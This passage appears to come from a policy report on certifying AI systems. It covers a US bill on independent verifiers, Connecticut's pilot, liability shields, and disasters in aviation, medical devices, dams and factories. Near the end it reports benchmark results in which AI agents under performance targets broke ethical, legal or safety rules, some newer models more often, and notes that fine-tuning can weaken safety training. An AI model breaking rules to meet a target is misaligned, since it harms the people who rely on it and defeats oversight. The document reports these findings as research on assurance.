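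The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A favourable IVO report would be no defence against such an order. But the bill would make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The European power to act against compliant systems requires only a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

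The IVOs, but not the developers, would get a very strong liability shield, covering claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". As a matter of law, an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A claimant would usually have no right to see the IVO's internal documents until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case.

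Some protection from liability is defensible. A verifier with a few hundred staff could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so without a limit it might refuse to assess the most dangerous models. But near-total immunity removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful and blocks the lawsuits most likely to reveal a careless assessment.

The bill relies on licensing instead. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless the IVO had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO would therefore be safer reporting a weakness than overlooking it, which may partly offset its wish to please the company that pays it. But it might also list every conceivable weakness to protect its licence, which would make the important ones harder to find.

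AI Frontiers objects that under all the American IVO proposals, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. The House bill would require IVOs to show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, with the details left to regulations. It does not forbid developers from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Congress's auditors would report each year on the independence of the market, which might reveal such replacements to outsiders.

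The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could keep their generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because it is voluntary, but a state could not require developers to undergo a second examination of catastrophic risk.

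### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly passed the state's pilot twice in 2026. A section of *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) would have started it on 1 July 2027. Later in the same session, *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repealed that section and replaced it with a similar one, which takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends the pilot on 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and developers can choose whether to use them.

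An early version of the first bill contained a "safe harbor program". The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) records that the state senate removed it in the amendment that added the pilot. The remaining protection is much weaker. According to the analysis, a developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for risks within the scope that the state approved. The developer cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it creates no presumption or defence against them.

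Both enacted versions confirm this account of the evidence rule, in identical words. The analysis differs from the acts on a smaller point. It has the IVOs report each year to the attorney general, while both acts have them report to the Department of Consumer Protection. It also describes the pilot as a way to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The acts refer instead to "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing harm, so a developer could pass without anyone checking whether it obeys a particular law.

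The scope limit would matter in a lawsuit. Suppose the hospital's discharge-letter assistant held a Connecticut verification covering wrong drugs and doses, and a letter left out a patient's blood thinner. The developer would argue that the verification covers the omission because an incomplete list of drugs is a wrong one. The patient would reply that nobody had tested for omissions. The judge would have to read the approved scope more closely than most people read a certificate's limits before letting the jury hear about the verification.

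The pilot may cover data privacy and other harms as well as injuries, but a developer cannot use a privacy verification as evidence in any kind of case. Developers who want help in court therefore have little reason to ask for one. Even for injuries, the benefit may be modest. American courts often let defendants in negligence cases show that they met a recognised standard, and juries decide how much weight to give that evidence. The new rule makes admission more certain, but a verified developer might have been able to present the evidence without it.

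A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition is useful because it gives the developer a reason to keep fixing faults after the pass. But the exception is carelessly worded. Under the acts, the whole evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a developer, and that rule includes the ban on using verification against the state. A reckless developer could therefore argue that it was now free to use verification against the state. Under the more sensible reading in the legislative analysis, the developer cannot use the evidence at all, and a court would probably agree.

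The replacement act also weakened the state's control over the scheme. The first version required the department to sign a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, defining the scope of its programme and setting minimum standards for verification. The second drops the memorandum and has each IVO describe its scope in its application and set its own minimum standards, though the department can still reject the application or later withdraw approval.

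Under the enacted text, each IVO applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, the measures it will use and the level a model has to reach, and the department approves or rejects the package. This gives IVOs a larger role than the one described by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, in which the state sets the safety goals and IVOs check whether products meet them. An applicant that wanted customers could propose an easy target. The department would need its own experts to notice, and the lack of such experts in government is one of the main arguments for using IVOs.

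The act requires each IVO to have procedures for reassessing a model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the developer makes a material change to its training data, its intended purpose or the setting in which people use it. In the earlier example, moving the assistant to children's wards should prompt a new review. The act leaves the IVO to define a material change, and the developer would have to tell the IVO about the move.

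The act stops a company from using verification as a defence once the state has brought a case, but it does not specify how closely the attorney general should watch verified companies. Officials could still open fewer cases against them, much as environmental regulators inspected members of the 33/50 programme less.

The official evaluation may not detect such a shift. It is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins, and in that time the department has to approve IVOs and the IVOs have to verify models. Few injuries could lead to a lawsuit that reaches trial in that time. UConn's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy will then report to legislators by 31 January 2029, according to the university's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). The act's suggested criteria for the evaluation include company participation, effects on innovation and whether the pilot reduced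 harm as intended. They don't include whether officials, hospitals or users checked verified systems less, although the institute could add that.

### How large a legal benefit should be

Supporters of a legal benefit point out that verification costs money and few developers have to get it. Fathom argues that help in private lawsuits gives companies "a meaningful market incentive" to take part. If almost none take part, the public gets neither safer systems nor the records that an examination produces.

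Whether a legal benefit persuades a developer to pay for verification depends on how much the developer expects to lose without it. Suppose a developer expects to lose $1 million a year in injury lawsuits, and verification costs $400,000 a year. If showing the verification to juries cut those losses by 10%, the developer would save $100,000, which would not justify the expense by itself. A complete shield from liability would save the full $1 million, but any benefit that cut losses by more than 40% would be enough, so a legislature could attract this developer without abolishing all of its liability. The required cut would be smaller still if customers and insurers preferred verified products.

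Shielding a developer from lawsuits also keeps evidence from the public, because lawsuits uncover facts as well as compensate people. In American courts, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, and this is often how outsiders learn that a company knew about a fault. If a judge has to dismiss the case as soon as the company produces its certificate, nobody outside the company sees the documents. The faults most likely to injure people after a pass are those the test missed, so a strong shield suppresses evidence about the faults outsiders know least about.

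This loss depends more on a shield's scope than on its strength. In the earlier example, 60 of the 915 systems that passed a safety test were defective, and 50 of those had defects the test did not cover. If each of the 60 injured someone, a shield for any certified product would block lawsuits over all of them. A shield limited to the risks tested would block lawsuits over only ten, and people injured by the other 50 could still sue.

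In American law on medical devices, the legal effect of a pass already depends on how thorough the examination was. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a device that the FDA had cleared by a quick route, mainly by comparing it with devices already on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full FDA approval, which requires a detailed review of safety and effectiveness, blocks many claims under state law. This rewards thorough examination, but it leaves some patients with no remedy when the examination misses a problem.

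Legislatures have also written safe harbours that depend on a company's conduct instead of a certificate. Since 2018, an Ohio company sued over a data breach has had a defence to some claims if its security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework. Connecticut passed a weaker version in 2021, which protects such companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums courts award as punishment. In both states the company has to show that it was following the framework, so an old certificate is not enough. This means some investigation still takes place, but it also makes the protection less predictable, and predictability is much of the reason developers want protection.

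AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to IVOs that developers choose and pay. An insurer that must cover damages loses its own money if it approves a dangerous system, so it has a reason to keep checking after the policy begins. Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses such as wrong doses, because insurers can learn from the claims. In a catastrophe larger than the policy limit, the insurer loses only the limit, so it has too little reason to look for the fault beforehand. Insurance also depends on injured people being able to sue. If a certificate blocked their claims, the insurer would have nothing to pay and would probably stop checking.

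## What happened after the certificate in aviation, medical devices, dams and factories

Few AI certificates are old enough for anyone to have investigated what happened after they were issued. Under older certification regimes, inquiries and courts have examined disasters and worked out what people knew after certification and what they did about it. Four of these disasters involved an airliner, a breast implant, a mining dam and a clothing factory.

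The term "certification failure", which commentators often apply to all four cases, covers three different faults. A pass is false if the examiner's claim was untrue from the start, as when an engineer declares an unstable dam stable. A pass is narrow if the claim was true but didn't cover the danger. The third fault is discounting warnings, which happens when people do less about new evidence of danger than they would have done without the pass.

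A false or narrow pass can lead to deaths even if everyone keeps checking as carefully as before. To show that a pass ended the checking, an investigator has to find someone who had a warning that gave them reason to look again, but who held back because of the pass.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP implants | Brumadinho dam | Ali Enterprises factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What examiners looked at | The design, against US rules for airliners | The maker's design file and quality system | Engineering data on the dam's stability | Working conditions, including fire safety |
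| What they left out or missed | Repeated nose-down commands after a sensor failure | The silicone in the implants | The dam's weakness, which some engineers knew about | Barred windows and too few usable exits |
| Who relied on the pass | Airlines, pilots, passengers, foreign regulators | Surgeons and patients | Regulators, workers, residents, investors | Foreign retailers and workers |
| Warnings after the pass | A crash that killed 189 people | Reports of ruptured implants | Few; the main warnings came earlier | None known in the three weeks before the fire |
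| Who did too little | The US regulator and Boeing | European authorities, until 2010 | The mine's owner and the certifier | The certifier, before the pass |
| What reopened the matter | A second crash | A French inspection | The collapse | The fire |
| Main fault | Narrow pass, then discounted warnings | Narrow pass, which the maker exploited | False pass | False pass |

### The 737 MAX after its first crash

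The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner dating from 1967. It had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, then push it down again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

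On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight data soon pointed to MCAS. In a review of its own actions, the FAA (2020) explains why it let other 737 MAX aircraft keep flying. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same. On 7 November it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order specifying which procedure pilots must follow.

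The directive did not mention MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had removed a reference to the system from the draft because it thought an unfamiliar name would confuse pilots in an emergency. Most 737 MAX pilots learnt of the system three days after the directive, from a Boeing message to airlines. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure had different signs from the fault the procedure was meant for, which made it harder for pilots to diagnose.

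Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and they judge both Boeing and the FAA harshly. But much of their evidence comes from the two organisations' own documents and from interviews with their officials.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated that an unfixed MCAS would cause more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), its standard method for aircraft already in service, which combines how often a fault is likely to occur with how likely it is to kill people. A review board considered the analysis on 11 December. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing corrected the software, which it expected to take until July 2019.

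The figure of 15 crashes covers 30 years and a fleet more than ten times the size of the one then flying, so it does not by itself show that the FAA expected a crash within months. If every aircraft ran the same risk every year, and the fleet averaged 400 aircraft over the seven months to July, the estimate would imply about 0.024 crashes before the fix, or roughly a 2% chance of one. Officials could have thought that risk tolerable for a short time.

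However, the estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS went wrong. The expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that share.

| Share of crews that fail to recover | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100, the FAA's assumption | 0.024 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 70% |

By December, a faulty sensor was known to have set off MCAS on two flights, one of which had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and crews might have recovered from other malfunctions that nobody linked to MCAS. But if only 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, the chance of seeing a crash in the first two cases would have been about 2%. The Lion Air crash was therefore good evidence against the assumption the FAA's estimate depended on.

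In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in four seconds. The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. The FAA also had little data of its own to check that expectation, because it lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to HSToday's summary of a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

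When Boeing designed MCAS, it counted on pilots to stop a malfunction, and the FAA accepted this when it certified the aircraft. After the crash, the FAA used much the same assumption to estimate how dangerous the aircraft was, so the estimate could not show whether the assumption was wrong.

### Whether the certificate held the FAA back

The FAA kept examining the aircraft, and in January 2019 it began asking detailed questions about MCAS. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes the inspector general's finding that FAA engineers had not fully understood the system until after the first crash. A draft of the resulting review, dated 8 February, found that Boeing had broken no rules. Boeing had reached the same conclusion in December, although it told the FAA that it had not fully analysed the effects of a false sensor reading and had treated repeated MCAS activations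 as no worse than a single one.

These reviews checked the aircraft against the rules it had already passed. That was reasonable for legal purposes, but airlines needed to know whether the aircraft was safe to fly that month. On 14 February the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two senior members of Congress, and the FAA described the crash to them as a "one-off". Committee staff later asked Bahrami whether discoveries such as the reliance on a single sensor had seriously concerned him. He said they had not, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene.

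On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. On 12 March the FAA said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the fleet the next day, after satellite data and a part from the wreckage suggested that MCAS had been active on both flights.

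News reports disagree about those three days. FLYING says the FAA ignored its own engineers' recommendations to ground the aircraft. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* says the agency was waiting for better data and did not override an internal recommendation. Both accounts could be right if individual engineers urged a grounding but the FAA made no formal recommendation. MarketBeat's *Report FAA overruled engineers let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) quotes the inspector general, who said "individual engineers" in Seattle recommended grounding the aircraft. One of them made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed. An FAA official said this analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days.

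No 737 MAX crashed during those three days, so the decisions in November and December mattered more. Those decisions are the best evidence in these four cases that a certificate can weaken the response to a later warning. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before the FAA would certify it, but afterwards officials wanted data showing that it was unsafe before they would ground it. Certification is partly meant to shift the burden of proof like this, because an airline could hardly operate if it had to prove its fleet safe again every day. But after a new aircraft had crashed for reasons its certification had not properly considered, there was a strong case for moving the burden back to Boeing.

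The certificate was probably not the only reason for the FAA's response. Grounding an aircraft is expensive, officials blamed the Lion Air pilots, and the House committee argues that the FAA had grown too close to Boeing. Nobody can tell how much each of these mattered.

The original certification was also narrow. According to HSToday, the inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its weaknesses led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about the system.

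Regulators can act quickly even after certifying a product. When a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon, in January 2024, the FAA grounded that version of the aircraft within hours. The physical damage was obvious, and officials probably remembered the criticism of 2019. A software fault leaves less visible evidence, and investigators may need weeks to distinguish it from crew error.

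### PIP and the silicone that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants across Europe and beyond. European law let a manufacturer choose and pay a private examiner, called a notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design file and audited its quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not test implants or check PIP's purchase records.

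PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind, and staff hid the evidence before examiners visited. An examiner might well have uncovered the fraud by testing a few finished implants, or by comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

The pass was narrow because it relied on the design file and PIP's procedures to show what was in the implants. It also became false once PIP's real procedures stopped matching the ones it showed auditors. The same could happen with a management-system certificate for AI if a developer showed an auditor a careful process for approving updates while its engineers released urgent updates without following it.

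In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory and sent the company a warning letter about how it made the saline implants it was trying to sell in America. French surgeons later reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants, French authorities inspected the factory, found the industrial silicone and took the implants off the market.

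Some people may have taken these warnings less seriously because the implants carried a European certificate, but there is no clear evidence of this. Each surgeon saw only a few ruptures, which might have been bad luck, since good implants also rupture. Someone had to collect reports from many hospitals before the pattern became clear.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). The courts had to decide how thoroughly the firm should have checked the manufacturer. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary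 to meet its obligations.

Under this ruling, a notified body could do a limited examination but could not use the resulting certificate to justify ignoring evidence of a fault. This is sensible, but an examiner who does not look at devices or records will rarely find such evidence, so the duty to investigate further may never arise. The EU has since made unannounced audits of medical-device makers compulsory.

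Patients with the same implant and the same certificate had different remedies depending on where they sued. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims. The Paris Court of Appeal also found the firm negligent in 2021.

### Two passes that were false from the start

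The Brumadinho dam in Brazil held back waste from an iron-ore mine owned by Vale. Brazilian rules required Vale to obtain regular declarations from outside engineers that the dam was stable. TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, signed such declarations through its Brazilian subsidiary in June and September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for one type of collapse and signed the certificate, although 1.3 was a common minimum. A factor of 1.09 leaves little room for error in measuring the strength of wet mining waste.

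The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale over what it had told American investors. SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Cooley PubCo reports that the SEC also claimed Vale had known since at least 2003 that the dam was fragile and had listed it among six critical dams. Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims About Safety* (2022). It settled the case for $55.9 million in 2023, so no court ruled on the allegations.

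If the SEC was right, the certificate did not make people inside Vale relax. They already knew about the danger and wanted the certificate to keep regulators and investors from asking about it. Regulators and investors may have looked less closely as a result, but they had no access to the evidence that would have alarmed them.

More monitoring after the last declaration might not have helped. In December 2019 an expert panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers concluded that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it failed, although Vale was monitoring it with several kinds of instrument. A false pass is especially dangerous for systems that fail suddenly, because there may be no later warning.

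A factory in Karachi burned even sooner after it was certified. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified Ali Enterprises to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, including fire safety, child labour and working hours. A local subcontractor had carried out the audit. On 11 September a fire killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the windows had bars and the factory had too few usable exits.

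In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Arson does not explain why so many workers could not escape. A door that managers normally kept locked might have been open during the audit, but the auditors should have noticed barred windows and missing exits.

Buyers had almost no time in those three weeks to receive a warning and ignore it, so the case is not evidence about a stopping rule after certification. It does show how little a distant buyer can learn from a certificate. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount retailer, which had also commissioned its own audits. RINA hired a subcontractor and KiK depended on the auditors' reports, so the people who decided whether to buy from the factory were not the ones who visited it.

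RINA suspended its SA8000 work in Pakistan after the fire. Unions and international clothing brands later agreed on a binding safety programme for the country, with independent inspections and a complaints procedure for workers. Workers know which doors stay locked on ordinary days, so they can report faults that an auditor on a short visit would miss.

### What disasters leave out

These four cases cannot show how often certification fails, because all of them became famous for the deaths involved. Similarly, a study limited to drivers who died wearing seat belts would find that belts failed every time. To judge whether certification or inspection makes people safer, researchers also need to study the places where nothing went wrong.

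The best study of inspections is *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, and the researchers compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not. Injury rates fell 9.4% further at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% further. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

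Random selection makes this stronger evidence than most studies of certification, because careful employers could not volunteer for an inspection. Some workplaces must have come through with few or no violations, and their managers could have taken that as a reason to be less careful. The 9.4% figure already includes the effect of any such complacency, so on average the benefits of inspection outweighed it.

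These were government inspections, however, and inspectors could impose fines. A certifier paid by its client has less power and less reason to be strict. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied certification itself in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), using American injury data on workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about another 20% compared with similar workplaces.

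This supports the complement hypothesis, even though a management-system certificate covers only procedures. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because a new manager who cares about safety might seek certification and also replace old machinery, and some of the improvement attributed to the certificate could come from the machinery. A firm could also under-report injuries to protect its certificate, though better record-keeping would raise the reported figures.

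The two results also allow a rough check on whether inspection relief leaves workers worse off. Suppose certification reduces injuries by 20% and an inspection reduces them by 9.4%. If a regulator stopped inspecting a certified workplace, the injury rate there would be 80% of the original, compared with about 91% at a workplace that was inspected but not certified. If certification reduced injuries by less than 9.4%, as it might where auditors are lax, workers would be better off with the inspection. The calculation is also of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters, because a factory can reduce cuts and falls by a fifth and still have locked fire exits.

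### How aviation keeps certified aircraft under review

An aircraft's certificate does not end the FAA's interest in it. Aviation regulators call the work of keeping aircraft safe during their service lives continuing airworthiness. FAA describes its process in several steps:

1. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions and defects to the FAA. Airlines and others can report voluntarily.
2. Engineers who know the relevant part judge how urgent the problem is and look for possible causes.
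3. Specialists estimate the risk to the whole fleet and to each aircraft. If either exceeds the FAA's guidelines, they calculate how soon somebody must correct the fault.
4. A corrective action review board, made up of experts from different fields, questions the analysis and the proposed remedy.
5. If the fault makes the aircraft unsafe and is likely to exist in others of the same design, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which owners must obey.

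This process starts from a fault and does not require anyone to prove that the original certificate was wrong. It also links reports to a person who can order a repair. Without that link, a regulator can collect thousands of reports that lead to no changes.

The 737 MAX went through this process between its crashes, so having such a process is not enough. The FAA estimated the risk, a board discussed the estimate, and the aircraft stayed in service. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA's response followed its general procedures, but the agency had not updated its guidance for more than a decade and did not give all its engineers the same training. One of the seven recommendations was to document how the FAA makes key decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet. Congress also ordered an outside study of the FAA's risk method, which became the National Academies'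 *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

Aviation has a second protection because each country decides which aircraft may fly in its airspace. Other regulators grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA was still waiting for data. They had less information than the FAA but also less of their own work to defend, because they had not certified the original design.

The FAA's review after the crashes went well beyond their immediate cause. More than 40 people spent over 60,000 hours on it. The FAA made every compliance decision itself, though it normally delegates some to Boeing. The review found a very unlikely computer failure, separate from the sensor fault, that pilots would have had to correct quickly, and Boeing added a monitor to detect it. The aircraft returned to service after 20 months, with some changes that neither crash had directly shown to be necessary.

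New problems can still turn up in a well-known aircraft. In June 2025 American accident investigators issued an urgent recommendation about a safety feature in the 737 MAX's engines. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* explains that the feature could damage the oil system after a bird strike and let smoke into the cockpit or cabin. The investigators feared that crews did not fully understand the hazard. The MCAS case was similar in that pilots had not been told about the system and so could not watch for faults in it.

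### What carries over to AI

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, financial accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Governments tended to take a larger part in audits when the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the auditor needed sensitive information and a few firms dominated the market. These conditions describe frontier AI fairly well, so the paper recommends that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's outputs.

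The comparison shows how governments organise audits, but not which arrangements prevent harm. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the risks, and acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness directly. The 737 MAX came from aviation, one of the industries with heavy public involvement. But private auditing is not obviously better, since PIP and Ali Enterprises had private certifiers and no public examiner checked the product or the building closely. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to audit AI, which suggests that a government could officially take on the task and still depend on the developers' own engineers.

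The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certifiers might compete by lowering their standards. It recommended complaints procedures and the power to remove certifiers that perform badly. The Brumadinho and Ali Enterprises cases support this advice, but it would help less in a case like the 737 MAX, where the examiner was a government agency that nobody could easily replace.

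The most useful lesson from the 737 MAX is to recheck the certificate's assumptions after the first serious incident. Suppose a patient dies because of a wrong discharge letter. If the software firm assumes that doctors catch 99% of the assistant's 600 wrong letters a month, it will calculate that six reach patients, and it may leave the assistant running while it prepares a fix. At the 60% catch rate in the earlier example, 240 reach patients. The death is evidence that doctors may not be reading the letters as the certificate assumed, so the firm should measure the catch rate before relying on it.

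One fault can affect every hospital that uses the assistant, so a single body needs to receive all the hospitals' reports and be able to act on them. The EU's rules on serious incidents could provide part of this once they apply. Hospitals should also be free to suspend the assistant without waiting for the certifier to agree, as other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

Most AI failures are harder to notice than a plane crash, after which investigators recover a flight recorder and compare the flight with others. A patient who takes the wrong dose may just seem to be getting sicker, and nobody may think to check the letter. PIP's ruptured implants are a closer comparison, because each failure looked like bad luck until somebody put the reports together. Waiting for reports will therefore reveal fewer AI faults than aircraft faults, so hospitals need to look for errors themselves.

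Factory inspectors also have an easier job than AI examiners. They know what a locked exit looks like, and any two of them would probably agree about it. AI examiners have fewer agreed signs of danger, so the benefits that Levine and colleagues measured may not appear in AI until examiners know what to look for.

Withdrawing an AI system can be less disruptive than grounding an aircraft. Airlines lost the use of 387 aircraft when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. A hospital can often return to an earlier version of its assistant, or have doctors write the letters themselves, on the same day. Suspending an assistant should therefore require less evidence than the FAA needed to ground the 737 MAX. This does not apply to a model that its developer has released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

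## When a certificate goes out of date and what reopens the review

A hospital can go back to an earlier version of its AI assistant within a day, but only if somebody notices a fault in the current one. The 737 MAX that crashed still had the design the FAA certified, whereas AI products often change within weeks of passing.

### How a system stops being the one that passed

The most visible change is a new version of the underlying model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) notes that Google released Gemini Flash versions 3.5 through 3.8 within three and a half months. A product that adopted each version would go through all of them in less than a third of a one-year certificate's term.

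New models are usually better on average, but they also get some things wrong that the old model got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips and found no signal that predicts them across different kinds of task. A firm therefore has to run its test cases again to find them. Suppose an update cuts the number of letters the discharge-letter assistant gets wrong from 600 a month to 500. It fixes 400 letters but gets 300 wrong that the old version would have got right. Doctors who had learnt to spot the old mistakes would then face 300 letters with new ones.

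The damage also depends on how a firm uses the model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, language models judged how well documents matched search queries. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the rate of lost abilities was 4.8% with one standard set of instructions and 11.5% with another. A software firm can't rely on someone else's test of the same update if its instructions differ.

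Safety can also get worse from one model version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents in 40 invented work situations, each with a performance target that gave them an incentive to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. Across nine product families, the share of runs with a serious violation fell in five newer models and rose in four. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. In three other families, the violations became less severe. AI judges scored the runs and nobody checked their scores by hand, so the exact rates may be inaccurate.

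Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on examples of a particular job, changes a system without changing the model's name. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the data contain nothing harmful, so that it complies with harmful requests that the original model refused. Seth and colleagues publish software for repairing such models and warn that a refusal rate is not a complete measure of safety, since a model can also refuse too much.

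Studies of medical fine-tuning show mixed effects on safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, fine-tuning lowered one model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant safety benefit overall. Fine-tuning made UltraMedical consistently safer, but it made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical training has made a model either safer or less safe.

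Fine-tuning is also quick. In the experiments for *Lost in Refusal* (2026), training a small model on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on a laptop. The paper recommends repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning in every language the model will serve, including languages missing from the training examples. This matters to a hospital whose assistant passed its safety tests on English notes and now also writes letters in Polish.

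New instructions can change behaviour even when the model stays the same. The benchmark of tempted agents ran most situations twice, once with the target worded as an expectation and once as a command. In 80 of 473 pairs, or 17%, the model committed a serious violation under only one of the two wordings. New tools change what a mistake can do. If the firm lets its assistant enter prescriptions directly into the hospital's system, a wrong dose can go through without a doctor's signature. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that change over time, makes a similar point about add-on components: one that looks harmless in isolation may gain wider powers inside a working agent, and combining several can invalidate the assumptions behind each one's test.

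A test can also lose its relevance because people start using the system differently, even if no engineer changes anything. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

A change in setting is the hardest to notice. In two of the benchmark's situations, agents did nearly the same job, checking experimental data against statistical thresholds and writing a report. They committed serious violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, compared with 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The gap is very large, but two situations are too few to show what caused it. In a hospital, the change could be as small as a laboratory reporting a blood test in different units, which would make the assistant's doses wrong even though its code had not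 changed.

### How the odds build up over a year

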